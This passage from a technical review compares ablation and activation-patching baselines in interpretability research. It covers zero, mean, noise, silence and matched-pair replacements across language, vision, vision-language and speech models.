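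Dropout, a common training technique, sets random activations to zero, so a network trained with it learns to treat zero as a missing value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* considers zero ablation accurate in such networks, but warns that dropout also encourages a network to spread each computation over many components, which makes each component harder to interpret. For networks in general, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) cautions that ablating a component is not the same as removing it, though the paper uses zero ablation by default. Its method ablates random subsets of components and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does with regions of an image.

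### Circuits tested with different ablations

Two studies of language models examined how much the choice of ablation changes conclusions about whole circuits. Miller and colleagues studied a published circuit for the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2. The researchers who found it had replaced every component outside the circuit with that component's mean, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

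Miller and colleagues got lower scores with resampling than with mean replacement, but the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole components, not single connections. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating components, with a median well over 100% when they followed the token positions specified in the circuit. Ignoring those positions lowered the scores. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, even though the circuit stayed the same.

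Some of the variation came from how the scores were averaged rather than from the replacement. Averaging the percentages of individual sentences gave higher scores than computing one percentage from the averages, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that the original researchers might have found a different circuit with another method. They suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between the names.

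Zero ablation also tends to make circuits larger. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared both methods and found that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation. Its explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) concluded that circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task, but circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers are not. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, the whole-component circuit consisted of the heads and layers that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They zeroed each circuit and measured how far accuracy fell on its own task and on the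 others. Accuracy on a task fell only 0.7 percentage points more when they zeroed its own circuit than when they zeroed another task's. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

When Li and Subramani repeated the tests with means instead of zeros, the two gaps became 1.6 and 36.1 points, and the conclusion held. Across all combinations of models, circuits and tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons. With circuits from a second attribution method, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.80.

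These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues'. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit itself, a small part of the network, whereas Miller and colleagues ablated everything else, so the inserted values can affect their results more. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than the logit difference. Two sets of scores can correlate strongly even if one is consistently lower. With the second attribution method, the measured importance of the neuron circuits in the two Llama models fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zeros to 0.39 and 0.36 under means. The broad comparison between components and neurons held when the ablation changed, though the exact scores sometimes changed.

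Li and Subramani changed only the test, not how they found the circuits. How the circuits were found also made a large difference. For the same task, the component circuits from their two attribution methods shared on average only 23% of their combined members.

### Direct tests in vision transformers

Few studies compare these replacements directly in vision models. The most informative is *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026). DINOv2 and DINOv3 are image encoders trained without labels. Some versions have four registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and that the network can use to store information about the whole image. Earlier studies zeroed the registers without trying other values.

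Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers after every layer with one of the following:

- zeros
- each layer's mean over 5,000 ImageNet photographs
- Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the real activations
- the registers of other images, shuffled separately at each layer

They then tested how well simple classifiers could predict an image's class and label its regions (segmentation) from the network's outputs. The scores below are percentages for the small versions of both models.

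| Registers | DINOv2, class | DINOv3, class | DINOv2, regions | DINOv3, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 25.4 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Other images | 67.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points, while no other replacement lowered either model's performance by more than 0.3 points. The pattern was the same on a third task, matching points between two views, and in versions of the models with four times as many parameters. The networks therefore depend on μ but not on δ(x). Zeroing correctly shows that the network needs something in those positions, but a researcher who had used only zeroing would have wrongly concluded that the registers hold indispensable information about each image.

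The noise did no harm here because it kept the usual mean and variance, unlike the noise at three times the standard deviation that many patching studies add to their inputs.

To check whether the three harmless replacements had no effect because they barely changed anything, Parodi and colleagues compared the patch tokens before and after each intervention by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For DINOv2, the similarity was about 0.95 to 0.96 under these replacements and 0.61 under zeros, so the replacements did alter the network's state. For DINOv3, it was at least 0.998, which suggests that the content of the registers hardly reaches the patches.

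The size of the reference set made almost no difference, in contrast to Miller and colleagues' result for text. Using 100 photographs instead of 5,000 changed classification accuracy by at most 0.1 points. But the photographs and the classification test both came from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a different kind of reference image.

Mean ablation did hurt accuracy when applied to the class token, which summarises the image. When Parodi and colleagues replaced this token with its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros and no better than random guessing. They infer that the token's content is specific to each image. But the result was almost inevitable, because the classification test appears to read the class token, which was identical for every image after the replacement.

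They also conclude that registers keep the patches from depending on the class token. Zeroing this token lowered the segmentation score by 37.1 points in a DINOv2 without registers, but by less than 1 point in the models with them. Their objection about registers applies here too, since part of the 37.1-point drop may come from zero being an unfamiliar value.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of three language models and the vision transformer ViT-Base. Besides the usual methods, they tried replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value, which they found by sorting its activations into narrow bins. In the plus-or-minus-one example, this would give +1 or −1 instead of the impossible 0.

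ViT-Base classified 80.3% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly. When half of its attention neurons were ablated, accuracy fell to 48.7% with either zeros or means as replacements, and to 47.7% with the most common values. These differences are smaller than the variation between random selections of neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues observe that most attention neurons have values centred on zero, which makes the three replacements nearly the same. DINO's registers evidently differ, since replacing them with means had such a different effect from replacing them with zeros.

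Resampling reduced ViT-Base's accuracy further, to 39.3%, but the replacement activations came from images of random pixels rather than other photographs. When Parodi and colleagues used real photographs, resampling the registers did no damage. The two experiments also replaced different parts of the network, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage in ViT-Base came from the random pixels.

Neither study tested CLIP or a diffusion model. A diffusion model runs the same component at every denoising step, so choosing a reference set would also mean deciding whether to average the component's activations across all steps or separately for each one. Only separate means would preserve what the component normally does at each step.

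## Matched image pairs that differ in one attribute

Resampling gives a component a realistic value, but two photographs picked at random differ in many ways and may still share the attribute under study. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) kept the prompt fixed, changed the image given to the vision-language model PaliGemma 2, and measured features inside the model that respond to written text. Their activation fell by 36.8% with a grey image and 28.7% with random pixels, but only 16.6% with another image from the same test set. According to the paper, the last drop was smaller because such an image still contains some of the property that the features track.

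With a matched pair, the experimenter instead chooses or makes a second image that differs from the first in one attribute and is otherwise as similar as possible. This is the visual counterpart of swapping "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Golovanevsky and colleagues pair a photograph of a puppy on grass with one of a goat on grass. The second photograph has its own correct answer, so researchers can use the logit of "puppy" minus the logit of "goat", as they would in text.

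### What a matched pair measures

Copying a component's activation from the run on image x into the run on image x′ changes the output by roughly

effect ≈ (h(x) − h(x′)) × g

where h is the activation and g is the rate at which the output changes with it. If the activation is the same on both images, the effect is zero, however much the network relies on the component. Suppose that four components each have an activation of 1 when a certain thing is in the image and 0 otherwise, and that noise sets all four to 0:

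| Component detects | Puppy photograph | Goat photograph | Puppy minus goat | Puppy minus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Animals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fences | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Comparing an image of a dog on grass with one of a goat on grass separates the dog component from the animal and grass components, which a noise baseline can't do. But because both images contain an animal, the pair can't show whether the network has to detect an animal before it works out which animal it is. The goat image also has a fence in the background, so the fence component may seem relevant. Patching finds the components that carry any difference between the images and affect the answer through it, so it isolates the chosen attribute only if nothing else differs.

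### NOTICE

Golovanevsky and colleagues developed NOTICE, an early attempt to create an image equivalent of the word swap. They built image pairs using the labels of three datasets. SVO-Probes labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, and pairs it with a second photograph that differs in one of them. MIT-States labels objects by their condition, such as a modern or an ancient building. The third dataset contains small greyscale photographs of faces with seven emotion labels. Each pair came with a two-choice question, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

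The experiments tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on 500 questions per dataset, chosen from those that BLIP answered correctly. BLIP's accuracy was 66.1% on faces, 44.6% on MIT-States and 16.1% on SVO-Probes, so the selected SVO-Probes questions may not be typical of that dataset. For comparison, the experiments also corrupted the text by replacing both answer options in the question.

With matched images, restoring the middle MLP layers had a clear effect in both models. With altered text, the effect was mainly in the early to middle layers. With Gaussian noise, only the last MLP layers had a clear effect. Golovanevsky and colleagues also made pairs with Stable Diffusion, which repainted part of the original photograph to change its subject, verb or object. In BLIP, these pairs gave much the same pattern as the natural pairs.

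They then patched single attention heads, and called a head universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above the average in every dataset. BLIP had three such heads among those that connect the question to the image:

- A head in layer 3 mattered whether the image or the text changed. It links a noun to the image patches that show the object.
- A head in layer 5 mattered when the image changed. On two of the datasets, it directs attention away from the object.
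- A head in layer 0 mattered when the text changed. It reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract most of it.

In LLaVA, patching heads at the token of the correct answer option changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average. Patching them at the "Assistant:" token, just before the answer, changed it by up to 0.4. The paper reports six universal heads there in one place and seven in another, and all of them reduce attention to uninformative patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's heads link words to image regions while LLaVA's do not. The patching results show that these heads matter, but the descriptions of what they do are based on attention maps, which show where a head reads from but not what it passes on.

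### Is noise unreliable?

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise is unreliable for images because it missed the middle layers. This is surprising because noise also removes what the two images in a matched pair share, so it should reveal more components than the pair does.

Their evidence is mostly a visual comparison of heat maps. They don't give the scale of the noise, and their score is the rise in the right answer's probability, not divided by the total drop the corruption caused. A weak overall effect under noise could therefore make it look as if the middle layers had no effect.

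They also point out that earlier research found middle MLP layers important, but one of the studies they cite, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used Gaussian noise to find those layers. In vision-language models, Li and colleagues found strong effects in the middle layers using noisy pixels, and Liu and colleagues identified components from the early to the late layers using noisy visual tokens. So noise can reveal more than the last layers, although these studies used other tasks and mostly other models.

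A better test compares both corruptions on the same models and images. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether an image and a request were safe together. Each of their 60 pairs combines one request with a safe and an unsafe image. In one pair, a traffic light turns red. They patched the final prompt token one layer at a time and recorded the handoff layer. This is the first layer at which the patch recovered more than half of the change in the probability of "safe", averaged over pairs. For comparison, they added noise at three standard deviations to the unsafe image's visual tokens, three times per pair, and restored its clean activations.

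| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Handoff layer, safe activations in the unsafe run | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Handoff layer, unsafe activations in the safe run | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Handoff layer, unsafe activations in the noisy run | 45 | 19 | 24 |
| Correctly judged pairs where noise changed the verdict | 9 of 28 | 8 of 15 | 11 of 23 |

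The two experiments that insert activations from the unsafe image, one into the safe run and the other into the noisy run, are the most directly comparable, and their handoff layers differ by at most one. Noise's main weakness was that it usually left the verdict unchanged. It moved the logit difference only about a third as far as switching to the safe image did, probably because nothing in a noisy picture specifically favors the answer "safe".

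Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues calculated the noise results only from runs in which the verdict changed, and they patched the model's whole state at a layer instead of separate MLP layers. Their experiment therefore doesn't explain the heat maps in NOTICE, but it contradicts the general claim that noise points to the wrong depth.

Using noise instead of a photograph as the input image can change which tokens appear to matter. In the object-naming experiments of *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-4B received one image while the activations at its question tokens came from a different photograph. It named the object in that different photograph in 3.3% of cases when the input image was also a photograph, 81.9% when it was noise and 91.7% when it was black.

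These results measure different things. With two photographs, the image tokens and question tokens support different answers, and the experiment shows which of them determines the output. With noise, the image tokens don't support a competing answer, so the experiment shows whether the question tokens are sufficient. The matched pair is better evidence of the route the model normally uses, though it doesn't prove that the image tokens alone determine the output when both sources support the same answer.

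The prompt can also change how information flows through the model. When the prompt listed the possible answers, patching the question tokens in the middle layers did affect object naming, even though the images were the same. All of NOTICE's questions list two answers, so its results may not hold for open-ended questions.

### Backgrounds and editing artefacts

Golovanevsky and colleagues accept some background variation because vision transformers can recognise an object in many settings. But a model can recognise a puppy anywhere and still represent the fence behind it. The similar results from Stable Diffusion are better support for accepting this variation, because those pairs keep more of the original photograph. They suggest that background differences did not create the broad pattern across BLIP's layers, but they don't show whether those differences affected the results for single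 heads.

When used to edit images, Stable Diffusion sometimes added extra fingers to a hand, and it did better with simple words such as "grass" than with "meadow". Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, object that NOTICE's pairs can change the background or the main object along with the chosen attribute, so they edited only the region that a question is about. A language model proposed a change, such as "red" to "green", a segmentation model outlined the region, and an inpainting model redrew it. They checked the results by eye and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or altered something else.

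Wang and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, starting from 12,647 yes-or-no questions. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on the original image and differently after the edit. On these questions, information about objects passed between image and text at around layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations at around layers 9 to 15. The filter makes sense because patching has nothing to restore if the answer stays the same, but it selects for attributes that the model already handles well and edits that are easy to detect. LLaVA answered 93.4% of object questions correctly but only 77.5% of attribute questions, so the results describe a more selective sample of attributes than of objects.

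Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measured how much stray edits matter. Their image generator had also changed some pixels outside the intended region, so they made a second version of each pair by pasting only the edited region into the safe image. This region, including a narrow margin, covered a median of 2.65% of the image. Both versions gave the same handoff layers in all three models. They also tested 600 pairs from another benchmark, whose safe and unsafe images are not edits of each other. Among the pairs that each model judged correctly, the handoff moved by at most one layer.

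A loose match can therefore be enough to find the layer at which an answer reaches the final token, but not to find which image tokens matter, because the same position may show a face in one photograph and a wall in the other. For the unedited pairs, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues analysed only the text after the image.

With the pasted regions, they could patch the image tokens too. Before the handoff layer, restoring the tokens of the edited region recovered 57%, 34% and 40% of the effect in the three models, whereas restoring the same number of random tokens from elsewhere recovered at most 2%. The effect therefore depends on the location of the patch and not only on its size. But restoring all the image tokens outside the region recovered 30%, 42% and 32%, although the pixels there were identical in both images. As in Niu and colleagues' bar charts, the image encoder had evidently spread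 the difference to other positions, so even a perfect edit can change tokens outside the edited region.

Drawing the images with a program avoids stray backgrounds and artefacts, but it can change how the model solves the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* used drawings of single shapes on a white background, with questions about where each shape was. When the question tokens carried activations from an image with the shape elsewhere, Qwen3-VL-4B's answer still followed the image tokens every time. With mirrored photographs, its answer followed the question tokens in 89.9% of cases. The paper suggests that in a photograph, the model first has to find the object among distractors. A result from clean synthetic pairs may therefore not hold for photographs.

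### Opposites and the size of the change

Attributes such as "angry" and "wooden" have no obvious opposite, unlike "left". Golovanevsky and colleagues sorted the seven emotions into positive, negative and neutral groups and chose the alternative from a different group. For MIT-States, they used word-vector similarity to avoid alternatives that meant nearly the same as the right answer. Wang and colleagues dropped a few questions about properties that are hard to draw, such as "bright" used as a colour.

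The choice of alternative image determines which components patching can find. Suppose a component's activation is +1 for a happy face, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an angry or sad one. Replacing an angry face with a happy one changes the activation by 2, a neutral one changes it by 1, and a sad one doesn't change it. The angry and sad pair could reveal components that distinguish anger from sadness, which may be what the experimenter wants.

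Comparing the effects of image and text changes is also difficult because the changes may differ in size. In BLIP, patching heads after an image change had an effect of up to 20%, compared with 6% after a text change, and Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest that BLIP relies more on the image. But there is no common unit for measuring both the replacement of a puppy with a goat and the replacement of two words in a question. A larger image change would produce the same result even if BLIP relied on images and text equally.

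Dividing by the total change in output puts pairs on the same scale, but it doesn't make the effect proportional to the size of the intervention. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues moved the final token's activation in Qwen2.5-VL part of the way from its unsafe to its safe value. Moving it a quarter of the way recovered at most 18% of the difference in the probability of "safe", moving it halfway recovered 67%, and moving it three quarters of the way recovered 91%. With the halfway patch, recovery first passed 50% at layer 46, two layers later than with the full patch. We therefore can't predict the effect of a subtle edit by simply scaling down the effect of a drastic one.

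### Keeping the image and changing the prompt

Another way to avoid the problems of editing is to keep the image fixed and change the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an image contradicts a model's general knowledge. The researchers used 469 images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, with two prompts for each. One prompt asks what colour the strawberry in the image is, and the other asks what colour a strawberry usually is. They then copied activations at the last token from the run on one prompt into the run on the other.

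Each patch's score is the standard normalised effect, computed from the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the colour in the image. Neither run is corrupted, so a score of 1 means that the patch gives the run receiving the activation the same logit difference as the run supplying it.

Using the same image of a blue strawberry with two different prompts shows which components determine whether the model answers from the image or from memory. It can't show where the model represents the colour blue, because the strawberry is blue in both runs. If the image comes before the question and each token attends only to earlier ones, the activations of the image tokens are identical under both prompts, so patching them would have no effect.

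All five models answered well when the image showed the usual colour, but when asked for the usual colour on recoloured images, they gave it only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only images for which a model answered both prompts correctly. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of attention heads, mostly in the second half of each network, had a clear effect. Setting these heads to zero switched between 68% and 96% of the answers from the remembered colour to the colour in the image, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to the other prompt. Lietzow and colleagues infer that the models follow the image by default and need these heads to override it.

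Zero can be an unusual value for a component, as the experiments on DINO's registers showed. General damage from the zeros probably doesn't explain the result here, because the same zeros had little effect under the other prompt. But answers from memory may also have been easier to change, since the models often failed to give them even without the intervention. Comparing cases in which the two answers had similar logit margins would test this.

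*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied a similar conflict with image pairs. It took the activations of every token in one layer from a run on an object in its standard colour and put them into a run on the same object in an altered colour. In its examples, three models switched their answer from the altered colour to the standard one. Replacing a layer's whole state almost guarantees this, because the later layers then receive the same input as they would from the standard image. The test confirms that the colour information passes through the layer, but it doesn't identify which components carry it or which determine whether the model answers from the image or from memory.

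Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared their image pairs with 57 word pairs, which kept the same image and changed one word of the question, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" The handoff layers for the two kinds of pair differed by at most one in each model. They also calculated the average difference between the safe and unsafe activations of the final token for each kind. The directions of these two differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92, about as high as between two random halves of the same kind of pair. Adding the direction from image pairs to the activations of word pairs changed the verdicts on word pairs too.

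The agreement probably depends on what the word changes. "Beyond" changes the facts that make the situation dangerous, much as a red traffic light does, so both kinds of pair vary the evidence for the same decision. Lietzow and colleagues' prompts instead change which question the model has to answer. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also changed the question, asking whether the light was red instead of whether the situation was safe, the answer reached the final token at a similar depth, but the difference between the two images pointed in another direction. So the same matched pair can lead to different components or directions, depending on what the prompt asks.

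## Silence, noise, average energy and matched recordings in audio

Writing zeros into an audio network's input doesn't always produce silence, and some speech models output words when given silence. These problems complicate the use of silence as a baseline, although it seems to be the obvious value for missing sound, and photographs have no obvious equivalent.

### What zero means in a waveform and in a spectrogram

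A waveform is a list of numbers that gives the air pressure at a microphone, relative to its resting level, thousands of times a second. Zero means no deviation, so a run of zeros is silence. If a door creaks while someone walks past, the recording is the sum of the creak and the footsteps, and an experimenter who has both tracks can subtract either one exactly. Subtraction doesn't work this way for photographs, because an object hides whatever is behind it.

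Many audio networks take a log-mel spectrogram instead. To compute it, a program cuts the waveform into short windows and measures the energy E in each of several dozen frequency bands, whose spacing imitates human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each energy. Some systems also standardise each band:

z = (log E − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log E in that band over the training data. Setting z to 0 gives log E = μ, so the band gets its average level, not silence.

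Suppose the base-10 logarithms of energy are normalized with mean μ = −3 and standard deviation σ = 1.5. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the program needs a minimum energy, say 10⁻⁷. Silence then has z = (−7 + 3) / 1.5, or about −2.7, while z = 0 corresponds to an energy of 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times as high. Replacing the normalized values in a pause with zeros would therefore make it louder. Because μ is an average of logarithms, the energy at z = 0 can also be lower than the average energy. For example, energies of 0.1 and 0.001 have an average of about 0.05, but the average of their logarithms is −2, which corresponds to an energy of 0.01.

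### Five fills for a singing-voice detector

In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) tested how the fill affects explanations of a convolutional network that detects singing. The network takes about 1.6 seconds of music as a normalised log-mel spectrogram and outputs the probability that someone is singing at the middle of the excerpt. They used SoundLIME, a version of LIME that cuts the excerpt into ten segments, by time or by frequency, and replaces random sets of them with the fill. The three segments with the largest weights form the explanation.

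The five fills were zero, the lowest value in the whole dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's mean, and Gaussian noise. Mishra and colleagues first used each fill to explain eight excerpts. For seven of them, no segment appeared in all five explanations. In one excerpt with singing, the most influential segments were 1, 4 and 3 with the zero fill, but 5, 7 and 8 with the mean fill.

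Part of this disagreement came from random sampling. Explanations that used the dataset's minimum often changed when SoundLIME ran again on the same excerpt. SoundLIME drew 70,000 random sets of segments for each explanation, but ten segments allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets, so running each set once would have removed this variation. The disagreement remained when Mishra and colleagues dropped the dataset's minimum and compared the other four fills on 1,800 excerpts from two music collections. Explanations that used the mean were closest to those that used zero, while explanations that used noise often had no segment in common with them.

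The similarity between zero and the mean fits the calculation above. Mishra and colleagues class zero as a near-silent fill, but it is the average value in a standardised spectrogram, and they mention later that it could make quiet regions louder. They drew their noise with a mean of 0 and then standardised it with each band's μ and σ, so it is centred on −μ/σ instead of the average. In the example band, that is 2, well above the usual level.

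The researchers tested the fills on excerpts in which they knew which segments contained vocals. To make these, they took songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks, divided each instrumental excerpt into ten time segments, and replaced three of them with the vocals from the same moments. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the detector correctly reported singing, then checked whether SoundLIME's top three segments were the vocal ones.

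| Fill | All three vocal segments found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt's mean | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt's minimum | 7.2% | 62.7% |

Three segments picked at random would all be right in 0.8% of excerpts, and at least two would be right in 18.3%, so every fill did far better than chance. The mean was clearly best when all three segments had to be right. When two were enough, the mean, zero and noise were within four percentage points of each other, so any of them would work for finding roughly where the singing is. The excerpt's minimum, the closest of the four to silence, did worst on both measures. Near-silent gaps of a fraction of a second are probably rare in songs, and the detector may have reacted to the gaps themselves.

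These known answers show where the singing was, not which segments the detector used. Because the detector classifies the middle of the excerpt, it could reasonably ignore vocals near the edges, and an accurate explanation would then fail the test. Chang and colleagues' boxes around objects had the same weakness. The inserted vocals also had no accompaniment, unlike those in the training songs, and Mishra and colleagues think this may have lowered all the scores.

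### White noise and misheard words

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used white noise as a source of activations. They studied Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser in which an encoder processes the sound and a decoder writes the text, and Qwen2-Audio, which connects the same encoder to a language model. They synthesised 700 spoken sentences, each containing an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251.

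Glazer and colleagues then mixed activations from a run on white noise into the run on speech, component by component:

ã = (1 − α) × a_speech + α × a_noise

where α sets the strength of the patch. This restored the spoken word in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors and 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. Patches in the encoder corrected 130 and 171 errors, and patches in the decoder corrected 126 and 147. Glazer and colleagues were surprised that disrupting the encoder helped. They infer that it holds contextual expectations, which can override the sound.

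The counts are weak evidence for this. If the totals include every error that either kind of patch corrected, then patching either the encoder or the decoder alone was enough to correct 130 + 126 − 136 = 120 of Whisper's errors and 142 of Qwen2-Audio's. Correcting an error by patching the encoder therefore doesn't show that the error began there. The decoder has to receive "white" from the encoder before it can predict "rice". Noise in the encoder may blur "white", which would weaken the prediction of "rice" even if that prediction arose only in the decoder.

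Glazer and colleagues patched only sentences that the model had got wrong, so a disturbance could correct an answer but never make a correct one wrong. "Lice" and "rice" sound alike, and the model probably gives them similar probabilities, so almost any disturbance might switch its output from one to the other. Applying the same patches to Whisper's other 547 sentences would show how often noise turns a correct "lice" into "rice". Patching in activations from silence or from an unrelated sentence would show whether white noise in particular matters.

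Glazer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the encoder's activations to distinguish categories of spoken terms, such as fruits and clothing. Accuracy averaged 85.6% in the last layer, so the encoder separates many terms by category, though some of the accuracy may come from how the terms sound. Countries were the easiest category on average, and many of their names end in "-land" or "-ia". Classifying single terms doesn't test whether the encoder uses one word to predict the next, but a matched recording could. The experimenter would record "lice" in a sentence where both words are equally plausible, then copy the encoder's activations for that word into the "white lice" sentence. If the error disappeared, context must have changed how the encoder represented the word.

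The same researchers used different baselines to study another of Whisper's faults, in which it repeats a phrase over and over. On 102 recordings that tend to cause such loops, they replaced the outputs of the decoder's sublayers with either activations from clean, non-repetitive speech or zeros. Patching the cross-attention in layer 23, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. A single attention head in layer 18 suppressed repetition by 78.1%. Changing the self-attention or feed-forward sublayers had no measurable effect.

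These baselines test whether a normal value is enough to stop the loop and whether the loop needs the component. They are easier to interpret than white noise, which both removes the original signal and adds an abnormal one. General damage is also unlikely to explain the repetition results, since interfering with the other sublayers had no effect. However, Glazer and colleagues don't report the two replacements separately, so it is unclear how closely the two sets of results agreed.

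### Silence as the corrupted run

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced the whole recording with silence. They studied five audio-language models, which take sound and text together, from the DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral families. The questions were about an animal's identity or a speaker's emotion, gender or language, and each prompt listed the possible answers. During the silent run, they restored text-token activations from the clean run, then computed the normalised effect from the probability of the right answer.

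When Chen and colleagues restored all the text tokens at one layer, the effect grew gradually in the DeSTA models and levelled off after about layer 15. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero until roughly the last third of the network. Voxtral recovered earliest. Among single tokens, the last one always had the largest effect. They conclude that the Qwen models process sound and text independently for most of their depth.

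As with BLIP, another possible explanation for the near-zero effects is that later layers still take input from the silent audio tokens and can undo an early patch. The high effects in the final layers are partly a result of the method, because a patch at the last layer restores the state from which the model computes its answer.

Chen and colleagues call silence "strict and neutral" and argue that it removes the acoustic information without adding artefacts that could make the model hallucinate. Like noise, it keeps the number of audio tokens the same. However, a silent clip also indicates that nobody is speaking, but the prompt "The speaker's gender is" presupposes a speaker, and the model will still favour one answer.

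The answer a model favours when it hears silence affects which recordings enter the analysis. Chen and colleagues exclude a recording if the model answers wrongly in the clean run or correctly in the silent run, or if the sound doesn't raise the probability of the right answer. Silent clips of the same length are identical, so the model will favour the same answer for all of them if the prompt is also the same. If that answer is "male", the filter removes every recording of a man, and the results describe only recordings of women. A noise baseline that led the model to answer "female" would leave only recordings of men. Two experiments with different baselines could then disagree just because they used different recordings.

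The preference also changes the score of each remaining recording. Suppose the right answer's probability is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.5 after a patch. If its probability in the corrupted run is 0.1, the effect is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If its probability in the corrupted run is 0.4, the effect is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

### How speech models respond to silence

*When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) added irrelevant audio to written questions that needed no sound, and tested audio-language models including DeSTA2.5 and two versions of Voxtral. On arithmetic problems, five seconds of silence left Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy unchanged at 79.2%, but 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 9.6% for Gaussian noise. For Phi-4-multimodal, 13.0% switched with silence and 14.4% with noise. Longer silences generally had larger effects.

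Silence is therefore not equivalent to having no audio, but it may still be a good input for the corrupted run. Adding a silent clip to a written question adds audio tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues had audio tokens in both runs, so some of the disturbance may cancel out. A small change early in an arithmetic solution can also alter the final answer, while the tracing study measured the probability of a single token. Repeating the tracing with noise and with recordings of other speakers would test this more directly.

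Evidence from Whisper is relevant because DeSTA2.5 and Qwen2-Audio use its encoder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 61.9% of silent inputs and 99.9% of real recordings that contained no voice. Most other research concerns voice-free recordings with sounds such as traffic or machinery, so its results don't directly apply to silence.

Reported hallucination rates for non-speech sounds vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts every clip for which Whisper writes any text. By the same criterion, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation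 Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) instead counts the clips that Whisper's own filter fails to reject. The filter rejects a clip only if the model assigns a high probability to "no speech" and a low average probability to the words it has written. By this measure, the rate was 72.6% for Whisper small and 86.9% for large-v3.

Aparin and colleagues trace the problem to Whisper's training data, which came from the internet without manual checking, so silence, background noise and music could be paired with arbitrary text. On this account, an input such as silence can occur often in training and still be a poor stand-in for missing content, because the model associates it with unrelated text. Silencing part of a recording in an experiment may cause a similar problem. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites earlier research that found more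 invented text for recordings with long pauses.

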